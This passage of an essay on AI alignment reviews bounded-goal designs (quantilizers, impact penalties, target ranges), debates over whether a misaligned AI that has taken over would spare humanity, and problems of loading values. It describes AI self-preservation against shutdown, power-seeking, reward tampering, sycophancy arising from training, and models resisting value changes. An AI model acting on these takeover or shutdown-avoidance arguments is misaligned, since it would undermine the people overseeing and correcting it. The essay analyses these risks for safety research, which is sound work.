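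The main advantage of this bound is that nobody has to define harm. It also limits the expected harm from a plan to build a maximiser, as long as that plan is rare in γ. The content of the goal matters less too, since a quantilizer with the goal of making paperclips behaves much like a person who is good at making them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives a reason to want such a limit even when the goal looks right. It argues that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, and that no objective fully captures what its developers intended. Without a mathematical description of these gaps, developers can't tell which are harmless and which lead to disaster under strong optimisation.

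But the same factor of 1/*q* makes it hard for a quantilizer to be both safe and superhuman. Suppose only one in a trillion of the things an engineer might try would yield a working design for a cheap fusion reactor. A quantilizer needs a *q* of about one trillionth to find it reliably, and the bound then allows a trillion times as much harm as the engineer would do. The factors also multiply over repeated decisions. If an AI makes ten decisions as a 0.1-quantilizer, some sequences of actions can become ten billion times as likely as under γ. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when the actions in γ tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

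The base distribution matters as much as *q*. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli show that maximisers are not the only decision-makers that tend to gain power. Suppose an AI can reach ten outcomes, one by letting people switch it off and nine by staying on. If γ treats all ten as equally likely, a 0.2-quantilizer picks at random between its two favourites. Averaged over all the ways of ranking the outcomes, it stays on 90% of the time, as often as a maximiser does. Choosing at random is therefore not enough to make an AI safe, and the base distribution also has to make dangerous actions rare.

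### Penalties for impact

In Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the AI still maximises but loses reward for having large effects. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, gives the AI a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random. Before each action, the AI estimates how well it could achieve these goals if it acted and if it did nothing. It loses reward in proportion to the difference, whether the action would raise or lower its ability to achieve them. A planet-sized computer would make the AI better at achieving almost any goal, so the penalty for building one should far exceed the 0.0000000005 it would gain from a more accurate count.

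Turner tested the method in small grid worlds and in more complex ones based on Conway's Game of Life. The agents behaved cautiously and kept their options open. A superintelligence would be far more capable than these agents, and might find ways to change the world a great deal without changing its scores on the auxiliary goals. Simpler measures of impact have a more basic problem, which is that they don't track harm. For example, a penalty on the amount of matter moved would be larger for a landslide on an empty moon than for the death of everyone in London.

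### Agents with a target range

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) design an agent that tries to bring the expected totals of one or more quantities into an acceptable range, rather than maximising anything. The user sets this range, which the paper calls an aspiration. For example, a user might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for no more than a euro each.

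When the target is for a single quantity, the agent first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve from each state. Suppose its target is ten paperclips. It can take almost any action as its first candidate, such as one that would lead to 12 on average. It then finds a second action that would lead to fewer than ten, perhaps six, and randomises between the two. Giving the first a two-thirds chance produces an average of 2/3 × 12 + 1/3 × 6 = 10. After it acts, the agent updates its target for the new state and repeats the process. Dima and colleagues prove that this always achieves a feasible target, provided that the agent has a correct model of a finite world and can never return to an earlier state.

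An agent of this kind would have little reason to over-verify. Suppose it aims for an expected total of between 999,999 and 1,000,001 paperclips. A one-in-a-billion chance that it hallucinated all of them lowers the expected total by only 0.001, so the agent is already within its range and would gain nothing by adding sensors.

However, the range still allows extreme methods. It also allows strange gambles, such as an even chance of 20 paperclips or none, which also gives ten on average. Dima and colleagues suggest using the agent's remaining freedom to make it safer. The agent could favour actions with predictable results, actions close to what people normally do, or actions that leave it less able to create disorder in its surroundings. They advise against minimising or maximising any of these measures outright, because that would bring back the problems of strong optimisation.

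Living things also aim for ranges. A body temperature of 42°C is as bad for a person as one of 30°C, so the body works to avoid both, a process biologists call homeostasis. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, introduced grid-world tests for AI agents with bounded goals of this kind. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* proposes training AIs on such goals directly, with target ranges for most biological and emotional goals and diminishing returns for most instrumental ones.

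Language models that receive such a goal in words do not reliably stick to it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep a quantity near a target for 100 steps. At each step the model decided how much to add, and the quantity also changed at random by between −5 and +3. The model earned one point for each unit it added, but if the quantity was more than ten units from the target, it lost ten points for every unit of distance. If the quantity was 20 units too high, the model therefore lost 200 points, while adding those 20 units could have earned it at most 20. In other tasks, the model had to manage two quantities at once or harvest a resource that regrew.

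The models succeeded in some runs. In many others they behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then either kept adding more and more despite the penalties or maintained one quantity and neglected the other. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this to the behaviour of a runaway maximiser. The models had the full history of their actions and rewards, and plenty of room left to process it.

The experiment is small, with ten runs per model on each task, and the researchers found many of the patterns by reading the logs. Both models date from 2024 and were far from the strongest even then. They were also given the goal only in a prompt, so we can infer little about an AI trained from the start to pursue a bounded goal. The result is still a useful warning that a model can understand a limit and then ignore it.

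### What a finished goal leaves behind

Suppose one of these designs works, and a superintelligence makes its million paperclips and then switches itself off. The world is much as it was before, except that it has an extra tonne of steel paperclips. Nearly all the resources in the universe are still available, and the value of the future depends on what people do with them.

Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who can build one superintelligence could build a second, which gives an AI with lasting goals a reason to stop them. An AI that has finished its work has no such reason, but it also doesn't protect people from later superintelligences. If each new superintelligence has a 20% chance of having an uncapped arbitrary goal, the chance that none of the next five does is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

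A capped goal could instead be something people value, such as an excellent life for everyone now alive. If a machine with this goal and the machine that makes a million paperclips both stop when they are done, both leave almost everything to whoever comes next. Suppose that what comes next is worth 0.2, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1. If value is proportional to resources, eight billion excellent lives add almost nothing to this 0.2, so it hardly matters which goal the machine had. But it matters enormously to someone who cares mainly about the people alive today.

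The content of the goal also matters a great deal if the cap fails:

| Capped goal | If the AI stops | If it never stops checking |
|---|---|---|
| One million paperclips | People keep nearly everything | Everyone dies, and the AI uses the universe to count paperclips |
| An excellent life for everyone now alive | People live well and keep nearly everything | People live well, and the AI uses the universe to make sure of it |

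A human goal therefore works as insurance against a faulty cap, provided that its definition of an excellent life is right.

### The cost of sparing people

The AI in the bottom row keeps people alive because their lives are its whole purpose. Christiano argues, in a comment on a post by Soares, that a far weaker concern for people would be enough to keep them alive. Soares's post explains why an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them. Such an AI could burn the biosphere for energy. Even if it did not, it would probably surround the Sun to collect its light, and the Earth would freeze.

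Christiano replied that the AI would gain very little by killing everyone, and guessed that doing so would increase its resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. If it spared people, it would lose resources mostly through delay, since it would have to expand more slowly to keep the Earth habitable. He thought the delay would be about a month rather than a year. A trillionth of humanity's annual income is roughly $100, and people would gladly spend more than that to protect the environment, help aliens or respect gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. If AIs are at all similar, even a tiny preference for human survival should outweigh the gain in resources. Christiano noted that a tiny preference for human extinction would also be decisive.

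Keeping existing people alive is a capped goal, which makes it different from the earlier case where an AI with linear utility gives people nothing if it puts a low weight on them. Suppose human survival provides a millionth of the AI's maximum utility and takes a billionth of its resources. The AI then gets a thousand times as much utility from sparing people as from using the same resources on its main goal. It therefore spares them, but once they are safe, it gains nothing from using more resources on them.

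A reader of Greenblatt's work on the subject gives a more detailed example. An AI loses one unit of utility for each living person it kills. It gains 1,000 units from each star it uses itself and ten from each star it gives to humans. It would lose as much utility by killing eight billion people as by losing eight million stars, which is far more than the solar system is worth to it. So it slows its expansion to keep them alive. But it would lose 990 units by giving them even one additional star, so it never does.

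### Whether an AI would care in the right way

Soares answered that his post was only about AIs with no concern for people. He thinks getting an AI to care about us even a little, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something similar to humans. But he expects it would then build an improved imitation of humanity instead of keeping the original, and he counts that as killing us.

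They continued the argument under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano's main evidence is that humans care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want, even creatures with no power over them. Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and our habit of using empathy to predict one another. He thinks aliens might have had a few of these accidents, but an AI would have almost none. Christiano finds this argument unconvincing, and the length of Yudkowsky's list does seem to weaken it. If many things can make a mind kinder, an AI's training may well include some of them, such as imitating kind people.

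Soares doubts that humans are kind in the relevant sense. He might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but he would rather spend it helping them develop into creatures that understand friendship, which the fish never asked for. Christiano replied that most people trying to help another species would ask it what it wanted, find out that it did not want to die, and do something else. He added that avoiding murder doesn't require a perfect theory of what is good for someone.

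Christiano's reply is persuasive for a species that can speak for itself, but other commenters question whether such concern lasts. One likes chickens and wishes them well, but would not mind a future without any. Another expects that an AI reflecting on its values would stop favouring existing minds over better ones it could create. This is a serious worry about hedonists and any AI like them, since a hedonium machine creates the best possible minds. It applies less to an AI that objects to killing as such. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that AIs might learn from human culture to respect the boundaries of other minds. Such AIs would not want to create humans, but would leave existing ones alone.

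Even an AI that wants to keep people and give them what they want could do it badly. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares list some of the possibilities:

- It grants every wish, and humanity ends the first time someone wishes for that.
- It satisfies people's spite and desire for revenge along with their love, including desires they would have outgrown.
- It governs people for ever by the values of the 2020s, or gradually steers them towards its own odd tastes.
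- It counts nearly all living things equally as people, and builds a paradise for nematode worms.
- It moves everyone into a computer simulation and leaves them alone, and the first people to master the simulation become permanent dictators.

They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. Some of these outcomes might be worse than extinction for the people involved. One commenter asked why an AI that was one-trillionth kind would not also be one-trillionth cruel, and thought a quick death might be better than taking that risk. Christiano accepted that an AI might have such preferences. He disputed only the idea that it would care so little about people, either way, that it would use them for their atoms.

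Vladimir Nesov is more optimistic in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. Farm animals suffer because people can profit from keeping them in bad conditions, but a superintelligence would have nothing to gain from mistreating humans. If it kept them at all, it could easily give them lives as good as their small share of resources allowed. Nesov thinks training on human text could plausibly make it care enough to do this. He compares this to human concern for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which few people would allow to die out if they could save it safely and with little effort.

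A critic of Nesov's post repeats Yudkowsky's analogy between an AI leaving Earth its sunlight and a billionaire giving away $50. The Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of a $100 billion fortune is about $50, yet billionaires don't send $50 to everyone who would like it. Nesov answers that billionaires can't afford to support every cause of that size, whereas there is only one humanity, and an AI would find it hard to overlook. This answers the analogy well, but Nesov also concedes that a stingy AI might let everyone now alive die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

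### Trade with distant civilisations

An AI with no concern for people might still spare them if someone else would pay for it. In the simplest version, the AI expects that as it spreads through space it will meet aliens who care about endangered civilisations, so it keeps humans alive, or stores scans of their brains, to sell to the aliens later. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell stored brains to aliens, but does not think people have this in mind when they ask why an AI wouldn't leave them alone.

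Other versions involve partners the AI will never meet. People in another universe, or another branch of this one, may have kept control of their AIs. They could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward those that treat humans well. Suppose an AI sees a one-in-a-million chance that it is in such a simulation, and the reward is a thousandth of a universe. The expected reward for kindness is then a billionth of a universe, which is about the most Christiano thinks the AI would have to give up to be kind.

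Christiano also appeals to evidential cooperation in large worlds, where an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. If it does other civilisations a favour that takes few resources, then similar agents probably do the same for the things it values. Soares says this has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely.

The reader who proposed the example with the stars gives two objections that don't depend on the details of decision theory. First, if humanity loses control here, the reasons probably apply in most similar worlds, so the few survivors elsewhere would have little to offer. Second, ordinary kindness is not enough to make an alien give up resources for humans. The alien would have to mind the loss of humanity in particular, so much that a trillion happy beings somewhere else would not make up for it. But the amount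 needed is so small that a few such aliens might be enough.

### Estimates of survival

Greenblatt tries to quantify these considerations in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Assuming that misaligned AIs have seized nearly all power, he estimates that about half of the people alive would die in expectation, with a 25% chance of human extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative.

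He starts with industrial expansion, which would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason to prevent it. He gives about an 85% chance that they would have at least a small reason, either because they care slightly about people or because someone else would compensate them. But he gives about a 20% chance that a small reason would not be enough. For example, the AIs might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, or competition might prevent any of them from slowing down. That leaves roughly a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68) that the AIs have a small reason and it is enough to save people. After allowing for AIs that care much more than this, or that don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%.

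Greenblatt adds a 4% chance of extinction because AIs want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and about 5% because killing everyone helps them take or keep power. This brings the total chance of extinction to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds about another quarter of the population to the expected deaths.

These figures are lower than some he had given earlier. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered this to around 20%. Christiano thinks there is about an even chance that a takeover would kill billions. The reader with the star example gives at most a 10–15% chance that AIs would have even a small reason to spare people, while Greenblatt gives 85%. They disagree mostly about whether training could leave an AI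 with a concern for people that survives strong optimisation but isn't enough to prevent a takeover. The reader thinks developers who could achieve this would probably have prevented the takeover too.

The breakdown is useful because it separates the ways people could die, though none of these numbers are measurements. A slight concern for people protects them best after an AI has won, when sparing them takes almost none of its resources. It protects them much less while AIs are still fighting for power. Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after a takeover, the most likely reason is a war between AIs, in which each has to grow quickly or lose its share of everything. If an AI values human survival at a millionth of its maximum utility, as before, and killing people would raise its chance of winning the universe by one percentage point, then it would gain about 10,000 times as much as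 it lost by killing them.

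## What must be loaded for a limited goal to make a difference

An AI spares people, or fills the universe with pleasure, only if it really has a goal that calls for this. Developers have to put the goal there, or training has to leave it there by accident. Suppose a company believes it has built a pleasure maximiser. The machine will produce a better universe than a paperclip maximiser only if four things are true of its goal:

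1. The definition of pleasure picks out states that actually feel good.
2. The goal is about those states, and not about a sensor reading or reward signal that usually accompanies them.
3. The goal still picks out the same states after the AI revises its view of what the world consists of.
4. The AI keeps the goal when it reflects on its values and rewrites its own code.

Developers also need to be able to tell whether the system has the goal. Unlike the other conditions, this one doesn't directly affect the outcome, because a pleasure goal that nobody had noticed would fill the universe with pleasure just as well. But developers who can't check a goal can't choose it deliberately, and they won't find out in time if something has gone wrong with it.

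Suppose that each of the four has an independent 70% chance of being true, and that the universe is worth 0 if any of them is false. The chance that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If a universe of pleasure is worth 0.25, an attempt to build one is worth only about 0.06. The chance of getting all four is probably higher than 24%, because a team careful enough to get the definition right would be more likely to get the rest right too. But a goal can still be worth much more than an attempt to load it.

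### Pleasure that feels like nothing

Yudkowsky's *Happiness maximizer* describes how proposals of this kind tend to develop. Someone suggests just making people smile, then hears that an AI could meet that goal with tiny smiley faces. They move on to pleasure, then happiness, then "true happiness", and finally an AI that does what we mean, with each proposal harder to present as simple than the one before.

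The smiley-face example began as an objection to a real proposal. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building what they learned into more intelligent machines as their emotional values. According to Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008), Hibbard replied indignantly to the objection that by the time people can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to make it much better at recognising those signals.

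Better recognition would rule out the smiley faces, but even a perfect recogniser of faces, voices and posture detects only outward signs. A superintelligence could build puppets that laugh and move exactly as happy people do, but feel nothing. Training would not reveal the mistake, because every laughing person in the training data is also conscious.

Developers could instead define pleasure as an internal process, such as activity in the brain's reward circuitry, or any signal that makes a system repeat its last action. A few lines of code satisfy the second definition, and hardly anyone thinks such code feels pleasure. The first definition looks safer but could also fail, because an AI that simplifies its simulated brains to save resources might remove whatever makes the activity feel good. The AI would then fully achieve its goal by filling the universe with reward circuits that produce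 no feeling, and that universe would have the same moral value as one filled with paperclips.

A nearly correct definition can fail completely, because an optimiser builds whatever satisfies the definition with the fewest resources. Suppose a hundred kinds of circuit fit the definition, and 99 of them produce wonderful experiences. If the other one produces no experience but uses 1% less energy, the optimiser will build only that one.

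Errors like this one would support Yudkowsky's claim, which Carlsmith quotes, about mutations in an exact description of worthwhile happiness. Yudkowsky imagines a description 1,000 bytes long. The more of its 8,000 bits are critical, the faster random changes reduce its value. If each change has a 10% chance of destroying something critical, such as the requirement that somebody feels the happiness, the description has a 59% chance of surviving five changes and a 12% chance of surviving twenty.

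Carlsmith wonders whether utilitarians would then have to regard one another as paperclip maximisers. On reflection, they might split into two camps with slightly different ideas of optimal pleasure, one wanting "hedonium-1" and the other "hedonium-2". It is hard to believe that either camp's universe would be worthless to the other if everyone in both felt wonderful. Some errors in defining pleasure are therefore fairly harmless, and the worrying ones are those that leave out the feeling itself.

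Arbitrary goals have vague definitions too. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) asks whether a paperclip maximiser should count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation. A wrong answer to any of these questions wouldn't change how much the universe is worth, since staples matter no more than paperclips do. Petersen also asks whether an object must have some chance of clipping paper to count as a paperclip, and the answer to that does affect people. If it must, the AI can't turn all the paper and all the people into paperclips, so it becomes much less threatening.

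### Wanting the signal instead of the thing

Even with a correct definition of pleasure, an AI can end up wanting something that merely accompanies it. In reinforcement learning, for example, the AI may come to want the reward itself. Petersen imagines a paperclip AI that gets a reward when its camera shows a big pile of paperclips, and learns to stare at photographs of paperclips instead. Interfering with the source of a reward in this way is called reward tampering, or wireheading.

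In *What Values May an AI Learn?*, Skade explains how training could favour the signal. Skade imagines a chatbot with three parts: an actor that proposes replies, a model that predicts how the user will respond, and a critic that scores each reply by predicting its reward. Human raters reward replies that seem honest, helpful and harmless. The critic could learn to favour replies that match what the model represents as true. But the model also represents what the user thinks is true, so the critic could just as easily learn to favour replies that match the user's opinion, since matching that opinion predicts reward better.

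For example, suppose the user is right in 950 conversations out of 1,000. In the other 50, raters punish an honest reply 45 times. A critic that favours honesty correctly predicts the reward for an honest reply 955 times, while a critic that favours agreement does so 995 times. Training an AI to cause pleasure has the same weakness, because raters can reward only pleasure that they see or people report.

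Skade warns that training may find solutions nobody had in mind, and repeats Yudkowsky's account of a biology experiment. Some biologists had believed that selection between groups would lead predators to restrain their breeding. Michael J. Wade tested the idea by repeatedly selecting insect populations for low numbers. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae rather than to breed less.

Skade thinks an AI that wanted only reward might, if it took over the world, seize its reward signal, force people to give it reward, or create human-like creatures to do so. None of these requires anyone to feel pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, doubt that such an agent would take over. Today's reward maximisers don't model themselves, so they can't protect or improve their own hardware and may never become superintelligent. The advanced AI they have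 in mind has a utility function that assigns value to states of the world.

An AI with a goal of that kind has no reason to tamper with its own perceptions. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that learns the way the brain does, compares it to a person who loves the moon. That person wouldn't brainwash themselves into believing that the moon is a paper circle on the ceiling, because they judge the plan by their present values and it does nothing for the real moon. Tampering therefore results from instilling the wrong goal, and capable agents don't all end up doing it.

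Petersen suggests that several reward signals from different senses would be harder to fake than one. Humans evolved roughly this arrangement, with separate rewards for eating, mating and other behaviors that on average lead to reproduction. But people who use contraception get the reward for mating without reproducing, so even many signals are far from reliable.

### The diamond maximiser

Even a simple physical goal seems hard to load, so the vagueness of human values may not be the main obstacle. *Diamond maximizer*, an article in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, poses the puzzle of describing a program that, on an impossibly large computer, would create about as much diamond as physics allows. The goal is precisely defined: a carbon atom has six protons in its nucleus, and it counts as diamond when it is covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Arbital presents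 the puzzle as open and extremely hard, although it involves no human values and sets no limit on computing power.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains one reason, starting with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program that might be generating its inputs. Some of these programs may model the world in detail, but nothing in them is labelled "diamond". AIXI's designers can interpret only the predicted inputs, such as the next image from a webcam. If they tell AIXI to maximise images of diamonds, it will take control of the webcam and show itself pictures.

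Suppose that programmers who know about atoms but not protons restrict the AI to theories in which everything is made of indivisible atoms. Carbon atoms have the label 6, and the AI's utility is the number of 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s. This works until the AI sees evidence of nuclear physics. No world of indivisible atoms would directly produce that evidence, so the simplest remaining theory is that a gigantic computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and controlling what its webcam shows. The AI then ignores the diamonds around it and tries to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation.

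A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody has proposed a formula for it. Rebinding can also involve value judgements. A diamond maximiser that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, still counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to our uncertainty about whether chimpanzees are people, once we think of a person as a collection of brain regions and abilities. The AI could ask its programmers, but it may also have defined "programmers" in terms of carbon atoms.

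Pleasure is likely to cause more trouble than carbon. Physicists have understood carbon well for about a century, but there is no agreed theory of what makes a brain process feel good. A superintelligence might discover that what we call pleasure is several processes that usually occur together, such as a pleasant sensation, an urge for more and a judgement that things are going well. It would then have to decide which of them its goal referred to, and if it chose the urge, it might fill the universe with craving rather than pleasant sensations.

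The puzzle is a somewhat unfair test in two ways. First, people went on wanting diamonds after the discovery of the nucleus, so some minds can carry a goal over to a new theory of matter without a formula. A trained network that already describes the world at several levels, from jewellery down to protons, may be able to do so too. Second, the puzzle requires nearly the maximum amount of diamond. An AI that turned only a tenth of the universe into diamond would fail, but on most views that value pleasure, a universe with a tenth devoted to real pleasure would still be far better than one full of paperclips.

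### Reflection and self-modification

An optimiser has an instrumental reason to keep its final goals, but this protects a goal only once the AI has settled on it. Soares, whom Carlsmith quotes, expects the first advanced AIs to be messy, with no clearly separate goal. The goals such an AI ends up with would depend on the details of how it resolves its internal conflicts.

Yudkowsky gives a reason to think this process could end almost anywhere. An agent can correct a false belief when its predictions fail, but nothing comparable corrects a goal. Carlsmith points out that human minds are also tangled and reflect, so this argument should make us worry about what people would come to want as well.

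Byrnes warns that useful habits tend to become rewarding in themselves, as when someone who keeps to-do lists comes to enjoy keeping them. An AI that wants pleasure might similarly come to like gathering energy, since energy is useful for making pleasure. When it later reflects on its values, it might decide that energy was what it wanted. Byrnes hopes the AI would usually keep its original goal, since a habit gets its appeal from the goal it serves and should therefore be less appealing than that goal.

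Petersen is more hopeful about reflection. Complex final goals are too detailed for anyone to program in advance, so an AI would have to learn them. But learning requires a standard of success, and that standard would seem to be the real final goal. Petersen answers that an agent can make a vague goal more specific by looking for coherence among all its beliefs and desires. When Scrooge comes to prefer warmth and good cheer to money, for example, he seems to have learned something about his ends. Petersen argues that if a superintelligence has to reason this way, it is more likely to become ethical than Bostrom thinks.

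Petersen uses Hortense, a character based on an example of Derek Parfit's, to illustrate what coherence might rule out. Hortense doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she must hire thugs to drag her there. An agent that reasons well would presumably not keep preferences that conflict like this.

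A pleasure maximiser has no such internal conflict. Its goal stays the same over time, so coherence alone gives it no reason to add friendship or knowledge. Petersen notes that the philosopher Allan Gibbard thought a perfectly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering. Coherence might improve a vague goal that already contains many human concerns, but it probably won't improve a clear and narrow one.

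### Understanding a value and being moved by it

Language models seem to have made it easier at least to define the goal. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines a machine that grants wishes literally. You ask it to get your mother away from the centre of a burning building, and it blows up the gas main and hurls her body into the air. Current language models understand that this is not what you wanted.

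In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, was evidence that alignment is easier than Yudkowsky and Soares had thought. Barnett separates three things:

- An AI understands human values if it can predict what people would approve of, even if it keeps this to itself.
- Developers have specified human values if they have a function they can query to find out how good an outcome is.
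- An AI cares about human values if they guide what it does.

Barnett argues that GPT-4 bears on the problem of specifying human values, because people could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. Barnett cites several passages in which Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues had said that writing down a function for judging outcomes was a hard problem in its own right. Barnett accepts that Yudkowsky and Soares never doubted that a superintelligence would understand human values, and does not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values.

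Soares replied that GPT-4's answers were no surprise, and recalled predicting in 2021 or 2022 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than others. Soares thought specification was always less than a fifth of the problem, and that most of the rest was getting an AI to pursue any chosen target at all. Soares also denied that GPT-4 had solved specification, arguing that knowing what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre is very different from identifying something that would still be good after a superintelligence had optimised for it.

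Barnett answered that GPT-4 could do this nearly as well as ordinary people can. Soares said that ordinary people can't do it either, at least not directly or in a form that would be safe to connect to a superintelligent optimiser. Barnett asked for a testable prediction. Soares predicted that a model trained only on text from before 1990, when asked what superintelligent machines should do, would not come up with the idea of pointing them at what people would want after careful reflection.

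Barnett is right that, thanks to language models, developers no longer need to define pleasure with mathematical operators and memory addresses. But Soares's objection applies fully to a maximiser. A language model that judges a million ordinary outcomes correctly may still give its highest score to something strange, such as a puppet that looks blissful, and a superintelligence would search for exactly such outcomes. The dispute also leaves open what the function should measure. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute.

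If Barnett is right about specification, there is also less reason to choose a limited goal, because we can ask a language model whether an outcome is good overall as easily as we can ask whether it is pleasant. The remaining difficulty is making an AI care about either.

### Whether trained values carry over

In a 2025 essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith argues that concepts an AI understands early are more likely to shape its motives. Evolution couldn't make our ancestors want genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. Language models acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human text before developers begin training them to behave well.

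Carlsmith also thinks this training has worked better than one would expect if AI minds were deeply alien. Fairly basic methods have produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to situations outside the training data. When models deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly do so for reasons we can recognise, such as finishing a task, being helpful or playing a role. Carlsmith complains that people worried about alignment count strange behaviour as evidence that AI minds are alien but ignore its absence. But Carlsmith finds some of the model reasoning that OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research have published creepy, and thinks models' motives may well be strange.

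The experiments of 2025 and 2026 on models' preferences and self-restraint support both halves of this assessment. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were reluctant to have their values changed, as one would expect if trained values persist. But models ranked films very differently when asked for a recommendation instead of a preference, and the models that Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested often lost track of a target partway through a task. A value that depends this much on the wording of a question or the length of a task is a poor candidate for a superintelligence's final goal.

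A model with a 99.9% chance of keeping to a value at each step has only a 37% chance of doing so for 1,000 steps in a row, and a superintelligence would make far more decisions than that. An agent that cared about the value would notice and correct its lapses, but one that had only learned to act as if it cared might not.

No test on today's models can settle which kind of agent a superintelligence would be. Skade uses the term "distributional leap" for the move from situations where an AI can't take over to those where it could. Developers can't safely test what happens after the leap, because if the AI's values fail there, people lose control. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice. It could have many different reasons for acting that way, and most of them might not lead to anything good once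 it had more options. Developers wouldn't have to rely on behaviour if they could read an AI's goals directly from its network, but Skade thinks they are very far from being able to do so.

Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that optimising hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a nearly worthless world. Carlsmith's main response is that developers should avoid giving AIs such goals and aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power, which requires less of the AIs' values. Image classifiers are reliable enough to use even though they make some mistakes that no human would, and an AI's refusal to seize power might be reliable in the same way. This is reasonable advice for developers, but it gives no reason to expect a good outcome from a pleasure maximiser, which has the kind of goal that Carlsmith wants to avoid.

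### Whether anyone would choose a partial goal

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that engineers who could load every human value except novelty would be unable to load novelty too, and the same reasoning applies to pleasure. If a team could make a superintelligence want real, felt pleasure, and keep wanting it through discoveries in physics and rewrites of its own code, the team could presumably use the same methods to load something better. A team that can't do this won't create a universe of pleasure by trying. A partial goal would then never be the best choice, though a superintelligence could still end up with one by accident.

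The argument depends on pleasure being about as hard to load as human values in general. Let *p* be the chance of successfully loading pleasure, *v* the value of a universe of pleasure, and *q* the chance of loading human values in full, for a future worth 1. If failure is worth 0 in both cases, pleasure is the better choice only when

*p* × *v* > *q*.

If *v* is 0.25, aiming for pleasure is better only if it is more than four times as likely to succeed as aiming for full human values. A 50% chance of pleasure is then better than a 10% chance of full human values, since 0.5 × 0.25 is 0.125, which is more than 0.1. If *v* is 0.001, even certain success with pleasure is worse than a 1% chance of full human values.

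Bostrom (2014) notes that the best targets, such as coherent extrapolated volition, may be very difficult to implement, so it is worth looking for less ideal values that are easier to implement. Coherent extrapolated volition is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, were wiser and were more the people they wished to be.

Byrnes has described a plan of this second-best kind. It assumes an AI with a learned model of the world and a separate value function that assigns each thought a positive or negative score, as Byrnes believes the brain does. A thought's score depends on the concepts in it. If someone you greatly admire convinces you that the moon is wonderful, you will start to like moon posters and trips to the moon, and will strongly oppose anyone who wants to blow it up. Byrnes proposes doing something similar to an AI:

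1. Train the AI until it understands the concept of human flourishing, but isn't yet able and willing to undermine its developers' plans.
2. Find the neural activity that represents the concept, for example by showing the AI videos in which people talk about human flourishing.
3. Study when this activity occurs and what it connects to, to check that it represents flourishing itself and not people saying the words.
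4. Give the concept an extremely high value, and let the AI's other values fade while it learns new habits that serve this one.

Byrnes doesn't know what the AI would do next. It might prevent people from becoming something better than human, because that would no longer look like *human* flourishing. As it learned more, its concept of human flourishing might also split into parts, and developers couldn't control which part it followed. Byrnes thinks the result could plausibly be better than today's world, but he isn't sure, and he has no plan for getting close to the best possible future.

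Byrnes chose flourishing because it is a single concept that an AI could match to real situations. He considers coherent extrapolated volition so abstract that the things most similar to it are philosophical blog posts. To find the activity that represents being sincerely helpful, developers would have to observe the AI while it was being sincerely helpful, and from the outside this looks the same as pretending to be helpful.

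The plan is a good answer to the claim that developers can load human values either perfectly or not at all. But it doesn't give them a reason to choose pleasure. If they can find and promote one learned concept, they can probably do the same for human flourishing, which covers far more of what people care about. The result might still be a partial goal, because the AI's concept of flourishing would leave things out, though nobody would have chosen to exclude them.

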